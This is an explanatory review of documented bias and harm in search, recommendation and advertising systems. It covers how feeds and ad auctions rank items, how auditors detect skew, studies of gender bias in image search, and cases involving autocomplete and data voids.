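# Algorithmic bias and harm in deployed search and recommendation systems: what documented cases show

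## How search and recommendation systems work and what counts as bias or harm

Search engines, social media feeds, video sites, advertising systems and online marketplaces hold far more material than anyone could look through, so each relies on software to decide what a person sees first. This software, called a ranking system, puts items (web pages, posts, videos, ads, people, goods) in order for a user. A recommender system is a ranking system that chooses items without a typed query, as a social media feed does. For more than a decade, researchers, journalists and regulators have documented ranking systems that steered job ads away from women, gave searchers false information or put dangerous material in front of children. Understanding each case requires knowing how the system works and what its critics mean by "bias" and "harm".

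*Understanding social media recommendation algorithms*, a 2023 primer from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that specialists know a lot about how these systems work, but that this knowledge hasn't spread widely. Public debate tends to treat the systems as black boxes.

### One request through a social feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, traced a single post through the September 2025 version of that code. X has since rewritten the system, but it still works in the same four stages: it gathers candidate posts, scores them, filters them and assembles the page.

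Twitter users produced roughly 500 million posts a day, by the company's 2023 estimate. Running a heavy model over all of them whenever someone opens the app would take far too long, so a faster search first narrows them to about 1,700 per request in the 2025 code. According to X's notes on that code, roughly half of posts come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow, which the system finds using the user's past behaviour. Twitter's *RETREIVAL SIGNALS*, a document that accompanies the code, lists follows, likes, reposts, mutes and blocks among the inputs.

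According to X (2026), the rewritten system uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and another to turn each post into a list of numbers. The system multiplies the user's list by each post's list entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. A post that this search misses cannot appear, however well it would have scored later.

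Scoring is the job of a heavier model. For each candidate it estimates how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, open the author's profile and so on; the 2025 model made 15 such estimates. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. In an invented example, a post with a 5% chance of a like at weight 1 and a 1% chance of a reply at weight 10 would score 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Further multipliers then adjust the score. The post that Bekavac and Mayer traced was a reply by someone the viewer did not follow. The code's default settings multiply the score by 0.75 for each of those two facts, which would reduce 0.15 to about 0.084.

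This weighted sum is the feed's objective, the quantity its makers set the system to increase. It is based on engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. People at X choose the weights, which the company added to its public code in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The probabilities come from a trained model. X says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the rewritten system, so that a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) works out relevance from the user's engagement history. The model's learned numbers can therefore favour some kind of post without any readable rule that shows it. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called the rewritten code less transparent than one might at first assume.

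Before scoring posts, X's system applies simple rules that drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen and, in the 2025 code, posts more than 48 hours old. After scoring, four filters can remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The released code leaves these four filters off by default and does not show whether X runs them. A label can also limit a post's visibility without removing it. In August 2026 X announced a tool that shows users the labels on their own posts and accounts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*).

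To assemble the page, the system orders the remaining posts and adds other material around them. The 2025 code inserted about twenty other modules at fixed positions, including ads and suggestions of accounts to follow.

A group of authors could lose exposure (what the system shows to users) at any of these points. The candidate search might rarely find them, the model might score them too low, a filter might mislabel them, or the page might place them below other modules. Someone counting views from outside would see the same shortfall in every case, but each would need a different repair. For this reason, Bekavac and Mayer argue for reading code alongside tests of a system's output, because the code can help locate a skew that the tests reveal.

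### Search engines and ad auctions

A search engine starts from a query, which it looks up in an index built beforehand. Automatic programs fetch pages from across the web and build this index, which lists the pages that contain each word, much like the index of a book. The engine often matches on meaning as well as on exact words. It orders the pages it finds by relevance signals, including how well the text fits the query, how many other sites link to the page, how recent it is, where the searcher is and what earlier searchers clicked. It then filters them and assembles the results page, as in a feed.

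Search engines are easier to judge than recommendation feeds because anyone can enter the same query and check whether the results answer it. With a feed, there is no query to check the results against, since the system predicts what the user wants, and two people rarely see the same page.

Advertising systems also involve advertisers, who pay for placement. Whenever a page has room for an ad, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers whose chosen audience includes the person viewing the page. In a typical design, the platform multiplies each bid by its estimate of how likely the person is to click, so the highest bidder doesn't always win. For example, a bid of $1.00 per click with a predicted click rate of 2% is worth an expected 2 cents to the platform, so it loses to a bid of $0.50 with a predicted rate of 5%, which is worth 2.5 cents.

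An advertiser decides who may see an ad. Ad delivery is the platform's choice of who sees it among the people the advertiser allowed, and it depends on the platform's predictions and the competing bids. Even if the advertiser targets everyone, the audience can be lopsided.

### How clicks train the next ranking

All these systems learn from what users do, which depends on what the systems showed them. Position bias is people's tendency to click an item because of its place on the page, regardless of its quality. Suppose two posts are equally good, and one in ten users who notice either post will click it. One post is at the top of the page, where 80% of users notice it, and the other is further down, where 20% do. Out of 100 visits, the top post gets 8 clicks and the lower post gets 2. A model trained on those raw counts will score the top post four times as high and put it back at the top,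 where it will get more clicks, creating a feedback loop.

Engineers have long known about the problem and have ways to correct for it. A common one is to swap items at random for a small share of users, estimate from this how often people notice each position, and divide each item's clicks by the rate for its position. In the example, 8 ÷ 0.8 and 2 ÷ 0.2 both come to 10, so the false difference disappears. But this correction can't help an item that the system never showed, because the item has no clicks to correct. New sellers, small publishers and people from groups that the old ranking rarely showed can stay at the bottom for lack of data, without anyone deciding to put them there.

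The feedback loop also makes it hard to predict a ranking rule's effect from the rule itself. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* warned against concluding that such posts reached two to four times as many people. A higher score brings extra views, which bring reactions that change later scores, so a post's reach might increase less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the actual effect, and it would need to have run an experiment to find out.

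### Bias and its baseline

Bias is a systematic departure from a stated baseline. "Systematic" means that the departure recurs over many requests, so a single odd result is weak evidence of bias. Choosing a baseline is harder than showing that a departure recurs, because the same results can count as biased under one baseline and unbiased under another.

In a hypothetical town, an ad for electricians' jobs reaches 1,000 people, of whom 200, or 20%, belong to an ethnic minority. If the standard is equal shares for the minority and the majority, 50% each, the ad badly under-reaches the minority. If the standard is the minority's share of the town's population, which is 12%, the ad over-reaches it. If the standard is the minority's share of the town's qualified electricians, which is also 20%, the ad shows no bias.

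For a job ad, the share among qualified people is often the natural baseline. But if employers kept the minority out of the trade for decades, the pool of qualified people already reflects that exclusion, and an ad that matches the pool perpetuates it. This baseline hardly makes sense for an apprenticeship that requires no qualifications. Equal shares would be odd for an electrician job ad but quite reasonable for the space that a news search gives to two candidates in an election. Choosing a baseline means taking a view about what the system ought to do, so the strength of an accusation of bias depends on the case for its baseline.

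Studies of social feeds often use a chronological feed as the baseline, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without algorithmic selection. Amplification is how much more exposure an item gets under a given ranking than under such a baseline. The chronological feed is easy to define and reproduce, but it isn't neutral, since accounts that post more often get more exposure. Studies of advertising usually compare the audience an ad reached with the audience eligible to see it, and call the difference skew.

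Some biases are intended. A search for "pizza" that favours restaurants near the searcher is biased by distance, and few people would object. Calling a bias wrong therefore requires a reason beyond the fact that it exists.

### Four kinds of problem behaviour

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 algorithm audits, which are systematic tests of what a system does, and sorted the behaviour they examined into four kinds. The examples here are simple illustrations.

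- Discrimination: the system treats or serves people worse because of the group they belong to. An ad platform delivers a job ad mostly to men although the employer asked for both sexes.
- Distortion: the system gives a misleading picture of some reality. A search engine fills its page on a disputed event with outlets from one side.
- Exploitation: the system makes improper use of other people's content or of sensitive personal data. An ad platform infers from someone's browsing that they are ill, and lets advertisers aim at them.
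- Misjudgement: the system gets a prediction or a classification wrong. A spam filter removes an ordinary post.

These categories can overlap. For example, a spam filter that wrongly removes posts in one dialect more often than in others misjudges the posts and discriminates against their writers. Such overlap may explain why Bandy and a second coder agreed only moderately when they first sorted the same 12 studies separately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). After they revised the scheme, they agreed completely on another 12 studies.

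Of the 62 audits, 29 were about distortion and 21 about discrimination. By type of system, 25 covered search, 12 advertising and only 8 recommendation. These proportions probably reflect what outsiders could test at the time more than where the problems were, because search pages are easy to collect but other people's feeds are not.

### Exposure, causation and responsibility

Bandy counted a behaviour as problematic when it causes "harm (or potential harm)", so a behaviour could qualify without evidence that it had harmed anyone. The review excluded nine papers because they studied how people experience a system and did not test the system itself. Audits therefore mainly establish what a system did. How it affected people is a separate question, and public argument often confuses the two, along with the question of who is responsible.

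In a hypothetical case, a video site recommends a string of videos about a fake cancer cure, and a viewer gives up treatment. The claim that the site recommended the videos is about exposure, and could be checked against the viewer's history or the company's logs. The claim that the recommendations made the viewer give up treatment is about causation, and testing it requires some idea of what would have happened without them. This is difficult to establish because people who already distrust their doctors are more likely to watch such videos and so to be recommended more of them. An experiment that randomly assigns different rankings to users can separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of existing distrust across a large group, but it can seldom show why one person gave up treatment. The claim that the company is responsible is about its duties, and depends on what it knew,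 what it could reasonably have done, and what the law requires.

If a critic publishes screenshots of a system's recommendations and the company replies that no study has shown harm, both can be telling the truth because they are making different claims.

Proving causation does not automatically establish responsibility either. In the United States, Section 230 shields online services from liability for content that others supply, so a plaintiff might show that a post did damage and still lose. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires services with more than 45 million monthly users there to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, and a company can break that rule even if no injured person has been identified. Bekavac and Mayer argue that the legal protections on both sides of the Atlantic cover what users post but not the platform's own design decisions, such as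 a boost for paying accounts. If they are right, it matters a great deal which part of the system produced a given exposure. In 2023, the US Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations.

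## How bias and harm are detected

A platform's logs record what its ranking system showed to each user, but outsiders rarely see them. Researchers, journalists and regulators have had to collect evidence in other ways, and the method they choose limits what they can find.

### Scraping and paired tests

The simplest method is direct scraping, in which a program sends queries to a search engine, or opens pages on a site, and saves the results. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found that 87 had scraped results without imitating any particular kind of user. Scraping requires few resources, and other people can repeat it. It suits questions with a clear baseline, such as whether the share of women in image searches for "doctor" is lower than their share among working doctors.

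A scraper with no history gets the results that the system gives to a new user. *8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) quotes a YouTube audit in which recommendations requested through YouTube's API (an interface that lets programs request data) were much the same as those shown in a browser with no login or viewing history. A study that relies on the API could easily miss what YouTube recommends to someone who has used it for years.

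A paired test compares two requests that differ in only one respect. The idea is older than the web. Bandy notes that government economists developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version, in which Wilson and Caliskan ranked CVs that were identical except for the names against a job description. Any consistent gap in rank therefore had to come from the names. It's harder to tell why the names mattered, since a name can suggest class and age as well as ethnicity.

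On a live platform, two identical requests often return different results because the company is running experiments or new items have arrived between the requests. Careful auditors therefore compare two identical accounts as a control. If 5% of results differ between the identical accounts and 6% differ between a "male" and a "female" account, most of that 6% is probably noise.

### Fake accounts and ad purchases

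A sock-puppet audit uses automated or fictitious accounts whose behaviour the researcher controls. One account might linger on every dieting video while an otherwise identical account scrolls past them. If their feeds then differ by much more than random variation would explain, the difference shows how the system responds to lingering. Urman and colleagues counted 48 audits that modelled particular users in this way.

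Sock-puppet audits are limited because scripted accounts don't behave like people. A script can accept every autoplay suggestion for ten hours, while a person gets bored, searches for something else or stops watching. An audit can therefore be good evidence that a system will lead an account to certain content, but weak evidence of how many people reach it. Platforms can also detect automated accounts and may treat them differently.

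Auditors can study advertising by buying several ads, choosing the same audience for each, and reading the platform's report of who saw them. Urman and colleagues found ten audits that repurposed a platform's own tools, all of them about ad delivery. The viewers are real people, which is a big advantage over sock puppets, but the platform supplies the figures and decides which breakdowns to offer.

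### Records from real users

In data donation, real users give researchers a record of what a platform showed them. Some install a browser extension that copies posts or ads as they appear. Others download their history and share it. The records show what people actually saw, including the effects of years of personal history that a sock puppet could not imitate.

However, volunteers choose whether to take part, which can bias the sample. Suppose that 10% of a platform's users see 50 conspiracy videos a month and the other 90% see 2, so the average is 6.8. If the heavy viewers are three times as likely to volunteer, they will make up 25% of the sample, and its average will be 14, about double the true figure. The estimate could just as easily be too low, if people who watch a lot of conspiracy videos distrust researchers. Researchers can reweight a sample to match the population only on traits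 they have measured, such as age or sex.

Auditors therefore have to trade control against realism. When they use sock puppets, they know exactly what caused a difference, but they have invented the behaviour. Donated data records real behaviour that nobody controlled, so it's hard to tell whether a user's feed is full of conspiracy videos because the system recommended them or because the user kept looking for them. Some of the best evidence comes from using sock puppets to test how a system responds to a behaviour and donated data to find out how common that behaviour is.

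Even with real users, the result can depend on the tasks that researchers set. Bandy describes a study of 350 Dutch users that found no substantial effect of personalisation on 27 social and political searches. In New Zealand, researchers asked 30 people to rate results for searches that public officials might make at work, and estimated that personalisation removed up to 20% of the relevant results. The New Zealand sample is small, but both findings could be correct, because a search engine may personalise some kinds of query much more than others.

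### Randomised experiments

A platform can randomly assign users to different rankings and compare the results. LinkedIn did this with a new algorithm for recruiters' searches. According to Bandy, the new version produced gender-representative results for 95% of queries, compared with 50% for the old one, and LinkedIn then adopted it worldwide. Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that the new algorithm changed exposure, but not that more women got jobs.

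Few outsiders can run such a test, and the company decides what to test and publish. Urman and colleagues found only three audits led by platforms, one each by Alibaba, Twitter and LinkedIn. Such tests also have a technical problem because users affect each other. If half of a network's users get a calmer feed, they may write calmer posts, which the other half will then see. Comparing the two halves would then understate the effect of changing everyone's feed.

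Researchers can build an imitation of a platform without its help. In one such experiment, cited by Bandy, Epstein and colleagues showed people search results that favoured one candidate, and the number who said they would vote for that candidate rose by 39%. This is evidence that rankings can sway people under experimental conditions, but it doesn't show that any real search engine favours a candidate. A browser extension that reorders a volunteer's own feed comes closer to ordinary use, although it works mainly with posts the platform has already selected.

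### Complaints, leaks and court documents

Ordinary users notice things that auditors haven't thought to test. Rezk and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 at which 21 people audited a search tool built on a copy of English Wikipedia. The participants compared a simple keyword ranker with a neural one that was much better at interpreting queries. They wanted to know which documents were in the collection and how to seek redress, which the usual measures of search quality don't cover. But the researchers had also manipulated one of the rankings, and participants missed some of the manipulation because the neural ranker's good results had made them less suspicious.

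If that also happens outside the workshop, the most convincing failures may attract the fewest complaints. Some failures are invisible to the people they affect. A woman who is never shown a job ad, for example, won't know to complain. Complaint counts also don't measure how common a failure is. A thousand complaints might come from a thousand bad results or from ten million, and a news story can multiply complaints without any change in the system.

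Leaked documents can show what a company measured and what its staff believed, which no outside test can. But the person who leaks them chooses what to take, and a slide may leave out how the study worked. One slide in the Facebook documents leaked in 2021 said in its headline that one in five teenagers felt worse about themselves because of Instagram. Facebook replied that the headline could have noted positive or neutral effects instead. Hilbert and colleagues think Facebook had a point, since 37% of respondents in the same chart said that Instagram made them feel better. Both figures are survey answers, so neither measures Instagram's actual effect.

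In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. This can reveal emails about known risks that a company would never volunteer, so it is especially useful for questions of responsibility. But lawyers quote the passages that help their client, and a judge may seal the rest. If the parties settle early, the public may never see any of this evidence.

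### What researchers have audited

Most of the 62 audits that Bandy reviewed examined distortion or discrimination, while only 7 examined misjudgement and 5 exploitation. Urman and colleagues reviewed 176 audits, up to the end of 2024, and found that the field had grown from fewer than five studies a year before 2017 to more than 30 a year in 2023 and 2024. Recommendation was a much more common subject than in Bandy's review, with 55 audits compared with 8, but search was still the most common, with 78. Google Search featured in 67 audits, YouTube in 31, TikTok in 5, and Instagram in no more than 2.

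The gaps in geography and language are larger. One hundred of the audits covered the United States, and 24 covered Germany, the next most studied country. About 75% examined content in English. Five examined Mandarin Chinese, one examined Amharic, and none focused on Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers. Urman and colleagues searched a database of mostly English-language research, which might exaggerate the imbalance. But they also looked for audits published in six other major languages and found no empirical ones.

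These gaps matter because the same software can behave differently in another country, where it has different material to choose from. Finding no problems in English is therefore weak evidence that there are none in Hindi. The audits also compared a narrow range of people, and 32 of the 38 that looked at gender treated it as binary.

### The estimate that 8% to 10% of recommendations are "bad"

Hilbert and colleagues pooled 151 audits from 33 studies and sorted the recommendations into "bad", "good" and neutral. "Bad" meant potentially harmful, not merely unwelcome, and "good" meant protecting users, for example by giving correct information about vaccines. They found that 10.1% of recommendations were bad on average, or 8.9% without three extreme audits, and summarised the rate as roughly 8% to 10%. About a quarter of recommendations were good, but only 62 of the audits had separate data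 on these.

The rates are unevenly distributed around the average. Half of the audits found a bad rate of 5.9% or less, while the highest rate was 94.9%. That figure came from a study of YouTube Kids in its early days that started from videos already unsuitable for children. Another audit searched the Russian search engine Yandex for conspiracy theories and found that 72% of the results promoted them.

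Auditors tend to look where they expect to find problems. Of the 151 audits in Hilbert and colleagues' sample, 50 started from bad content, and they acknowledge that the sample probably overstates the risk. They still estimate that an average user might receive about seven bad videos a day. That estimate holds only if the audited recommendations resemble ordinary viewing, and there is little reason to think they do.

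Pooling different harms is also a problem. The audits covered misinformation, political radicalisation, harm to children, discrimination and mental health, and a dubious vaccine video counts the same as a video encouraging self-harm. Hilbert and colleagues defend the pooling partly because they found no statistically significant difference in bad rates between platforms or between types of harm. But some of the groups were small and their results varied widely, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Including four audits from a single study of children's YouTube channels raised the bad rate after good content from 3.3% to 9.5%.

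The 8% to 10% figure is best read as what auditors found in the places they chose to look. It doesn't measure how often recommender systems fail in general, or how much harm they do.

### Rare failures on large platforms

A rate far below 8% can still matter. If a system has a billion showings a day and makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of them, it makes a million serious mistakes a day, even though the company could truthfully say that 99.9% of showings had none.

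If a system fails in one of every 1,000 showings, an outsider who checks 100 random showings has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. The chance of finding none in n showings is 0.999ⁿ, so the outsider would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Measuring the rate takes many more. The usual formula for the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the failure rate, d is the acceptable error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, p is 0.001 and d is 0.0001, which gives about 384,000 showings. Comparing groups is also demanding. If failures are twice as common for one group, at 0.2% against 0.1%, an auditor needs about 23,500 showings from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

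All this assumes that failures are spread evenly across users. Suppose an auditor collects 3,000 showings, 30 from each of 100 users. If every user has the same 0.1% failure rate, the auditor will very likely catch at least one failure. But if one user in a thousand sees only failures and everyone else sees none, there is less than a 10% chance that the 100 users include an affected person. When harm is concentrated in a few users, adding users improves detection much more than adding showings per user.

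Someone also has to label each item shown as harmful or harmless. If 1,000 in a million are harmful, a labeller who is right 99% of the time will catch 990 of them but will also flag 9,990 harmless items, so about ten in every eleven flags will be wrong.

### Disputes over access

Samples this large are hard to collect without a platform's cooperation, and several platforms have restricted outside research. Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which used a browser extension to copy the political ads that volunteers saw on Facebook. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts.

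Clark (2021) gave Facebook's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. The company objected that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and other information, some of it not public, including data about people who hadn't installed the extension. Clark added that Facebook had warned the researchers a year earlier, and that they had declined its offer of a more comprehensive set of data on the targeting of 2020 election ads.

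The privacy concern had some basis. Some years earlier, an academic's quiz app had gathered data about its users' Facebook friends, which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica then obtained. But the Ad Observatory's extension seems to have collected much less. According to a letter to Facebook published by the Office of Senator Warner (2021), NYU and independent researchers had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of the ad and could not collect personal posts. The letter could be accurate and the concern still valid, since an ad can carry the name of the person who placed it.

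Clark had also cited Facebook's privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. But Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research", and that the company had since acknowledged its mistake. In Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the "risks" of public interest research*, a commentator who had discussed the issue with Facebook employees for years believed that the company was also considering how such research would affect its reputation and finances. Facebook's own data may well have been more complete, but anyone using it had to trust the company's selection, while the extension provided an independent check.

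CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Facebook's parent company Meta, let outsiders follow public posts and see how much engagement they attracted. Meta closed it on August 14, 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Meta said the tool did not give a complete picture of its platforms. That criticism was fair, because the posts with the most reactions aren't necessarily the most widely seen, but the partial view was still valuable. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool* reported that state election officials had used it before the 2020 US election.

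Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) says the library provides high-quality data that meets the company's privacy and security standards. Only researchers at academic or nonprofit institutions can apply for access, which excludes most news organisations. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the library "a very good-faith effort", but hundreds of researchers considered it insufficient, according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024).

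*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) has since measured how much such official tools leave out, by searching the platforms' research APIs for posts that sock-puppet accounts had seen. The APIs returned about 75% of the posts from TikTok's For You feed and 50% of those from Instagram's Explore feed. For the posts they did return, they supplied only 17% (TikTok) and 42% (Instagram) of the types of metadata that the platforms sent to a user's browser. Both companies have changed their access rules several times since the data collection, so the current figures may differ.

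X ended free access to its API, which left scraping as one of the few affordable ways to study the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, scraped posts for reports that criticised X for leaving up hateful and false material. X sued CCDH for breaching its terms of service, which prohibit scraping, and said the reports had cost it millions of dollars in advertising, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The Institute has filed briefs supporting CCDH.

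A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, holding that X could not use a contract term against scraping to avoid the high standard of proof for defamation (Knight Institute, *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*). On appeal, X argues that its complaint is about unlawful access to its data, not about the reports, and that CCDH was engaged in activism, not newsgathering (MediaPost, *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*). The appeals court heard the case on September 30, 2026, and has not yet ruled. The judges seemed sceptical of X's claims, and one doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information (Law360, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*).

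## Search results, autocomplete and AI summaries

Anyone can test a search engine without the company's permission. One of the best-known audits began in 2011, when Safiya Umoja Noble, an American information scholar, searched Google for "black girls" and found a pornography site at the top of the first page. Her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) documents many such searches with screenshots. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, credits her work with establishing that search engines often reproduce racism and sexism.

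### Web results and images

Noble attributed the results largely to commercial incentives. Because a page's text and incoming links affect its rank, pornographers had good reason to fill their titles and links with phrases like "black girls", while a club for Black teenagers had little money or motive to compete. Nobody at Google had to intend the result, but Noble still held the company responsible because it chose the ranking signals and made money from the searches.

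The results for "black girls" became much less pornographic in 2012, some months after Noble had written about them in a magazine, though she couldn't say whether her article contributed to the change. Searches for "Latina girls" and "Asian girls" stayed sexualised for longer, which suggests that Google had corrected the results for one query more than it had addressed the underlying problem. Screenshots can't show how many people saw a page or how it affected them. But the criticism hardly depends on such data, because it's hard to think of a baseline that would justify returning pornography for "black girls".

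Detecting subtler biases requires counting. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the share of women in the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations with US labour statistics. The differences were large for some jobs. According to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), women made up 11% of the people pictured for "CEO" but 27% of American CEOs, and 25% of the people pictured for "author" but 56% of actual authors. Women were overrepresented in the images of telemarketers, at 64% of those pictured and 50% of the workforce.

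For nearly half of the occupations, women's share of the image results was within five percentage points of their actual share of the occupation. Kay told the university that he was surprised by how good the results were. On average, an occupation that was half female would have about 45% women in its images (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). The study also found some evidence that images exaggerate stereotypes, making a mostly male job look even more male, but this evidence was weaker and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

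Counting the women in image results also doesn't measure how they are portrayed. Many pictures of female construction workers showed models in skimpy costumes. Raters judged the people pictured to be more professional and competent when their gender matched the majority in that job, although it isn't clear whether this was because of the pictures or the raters' own prejudices.

To find out whether such images affect beliefs, the researchers asked people what share of an occupation was female, waited two weeks, showed them image results with a manipulated gender balance and asked again. The images accounted for about 7% of the second answer. Someone who first guessed 30% and then saw a page with 80% women would guess about 33.5%. The effect of one page is small, and the study didn't test whether it lasts or accumulates.

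In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) compared Google Images results across countries. They searched for "person" in each country's main language, through a local connection, and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. About 90% were men in Hungary and Turkey, while the split was about even in Iceland and Finland. Countries that scored worse on an international index of gender inequality tended to have more men in their results, both in a first round of 37 countries and a second round of 52.

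The correlation in the second round was 0.50, so the index accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Scores for the 30 countries in both rounds were also fairly unstable, with a correlation of only 0.60 between measurements three months apart. The pattern is probably real, but it can't show that inequality causes the images, since countries differ in many other ways, including how much material exists in their languages.

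Vlasceanu and Amodio then showed 130 Americans images of people in four obscure trades, such as "peruker" (a wigmaker). Some sets had nine men for every woman and others had equal numbers. After the equal sets, 58% of answers named a woman as the more typical member of the trade, compared with 31% after the male-dominated sets. After the equal sets, participants were also more likely to pick the woman when choosing between two job candidates. These effects are much larger than the 7% Kay and colleagues found, but the trades were chosen so that participants would have few existing beliefs about them, and most real employers know more about the job they are filling.

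In the largest of these studies, *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, from "doctor" to "neighbour", in August 2020. They had three people label the gender of each face, then scored every category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Across the 685 occupations that they could match to official US statistics, the average score was 0.08 in the workforce (54% male) and 0.15 in the images (57.5% male).

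The study also found that images were more gendered than text from Google News, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the text scores came from how often words occur near each other, and the researchers had to stretch them to fit the same scale. Their experiment avoided this problem by asking 423 Americans to look up occupations using either images or news text, and then to rate which gender they associated with each job. People who had searched for images gave ratings that were 0.06 more gendered on the scale from −1 to 1. Those who had searched for text gave much the same ratings as a control group that had looked up things like apples and guitars.

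In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sources, even though women and men in the US workforce are about the same age. In a set of Google photographs of celebrities whose ages were known, the gap was 5.35 years. In sales, service and production jobs, women were older than men on average according to the census, but younger in Google's images.

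In the accompanying experiment, people who picked a woman's picture for an occupation guessed the average age of people in that occupation to be 5.46 years lower than people who picked a man's. That difference can't all be attributed to Google, because participants chose the pictures themselves. The control group, which saw no pictures of occupations, already guessed 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought of as female. Compared with the control group, people who had searched for and picked a woman's image guessed 0.84 years lower still, which is a better estimate of what the search added.

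These studies suggest that Google Images exaggerates society's imbalances modestly on average and badly in particular cases. They don't show how much of this is due to Google's ranking, because none of them compared the top images with all the images the engine could have shown. Some of it clearly has another cause, since a similar gap appears in Wikipedia's images, which come from editors rather than a search ranking. Their age gap was about twice as large as Google's (0.71 of an age band, compared with 0.37), though for a smaller set of categories. The problem also isn't limited to Google. Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, tested Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex and found biases against women in image results.

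Users may make stereotyping in image search worse. Kay and colleagues found that people preferred images that matched an occupation's stereotype and gave higher ratings to result pages that contained more of them. An engine that learns from clicks could therefore drift towards stereotypes even if its results were representative at first. In 2022, Google announced that it would use a ten-tone skin colour scale to show a wider range of people in image results. To make a similar change for occupations, it would have to decide whether the images for "CEO" should reflect the share of men and women among today's CEOs or show equal numbers of each.

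### Autocomplete

Autocomplete suggests ways to finish a query as the user types. It finds earlier queries that begin with the same letters and ranks them mainly by how often people have entered them, adjusting for language, location and recent surges of interest. Filters then remove suggestions that break the company's rules. Accepting a suggestion adds to its count, which can keep it near the top.

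In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in the *Observer* that Google completed "are jews" with "evil", and made similar suggestions about women and Muslims. Google removed some of these. Cadwalladr then found that typing "did the hol" brought up "did the holocaust happen", and that the first result for that query was a page of Holocaust denial on the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. Google first responded that including hate sites in its results did not mean it endorsed them. Later that month it changed its ranking, and Stormfront was no longer the first result.

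Google usually defends autocomplete by saying that it reflects what people search for. This describes the mechanism fairly, but a popular query isn't necessarily a popular belief. Many people who type "did the holocaust happen" may be looking for an answer to a denier. Autocomplete also shows that question to people searching for something else, such as when the Holy Roman Empire ended. Kay and colleagues cite earlier research which found that suggestions about racial and sexual minorities were more often negative questions than suggestions about other groups.

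In April 2017 Google published its rules for removing autocomplete suggestions, gave users a way to report them, and revised the guidelines for the people who rate its search results. It also said that about 0.25% of its daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content. Google was handling trillions of searches a year, so 0.25% would be more than 2.5 billion searches a year.

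A businessman sued Google in Germany because autocomplete followed his name with the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". He said he had no connection with either, and that no search result showed one. Google argued that the suggestions only showed what other users had typed. In May 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice disagreed. It held that users would take the words to mean there was some real link, and that the suggestions were Google's own content because its software had produced them. However, the court did not require Google to check suggestions in advance, and held that it would be liable only if it learned of an unlawful suggestion and failed to act.

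### Queries with few good pages

A ranking system can only order the pages it has. Thousands of good pages cover "flu symptoms", so a bad one has little chance of reaching the top. But when almost nobody except extremists uses a phrase, their pages may be the best match available. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd called such gaps "data voids" in a 2018 report, *Data Voids*.

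Some voids open suddenly when news breaks. Few people had any reason to search for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, before a gunman killed worshippers at a church there in November 2017. Searches then surged before reporters had published much, and people spreading false claims about the killer's politics had little competition in the results. Other voids exist because someone makes up a phrase, publishes many pages about it and then gets the public to search for it. Respectable publishers who have never heard of the phrase won't have written any competing pages.

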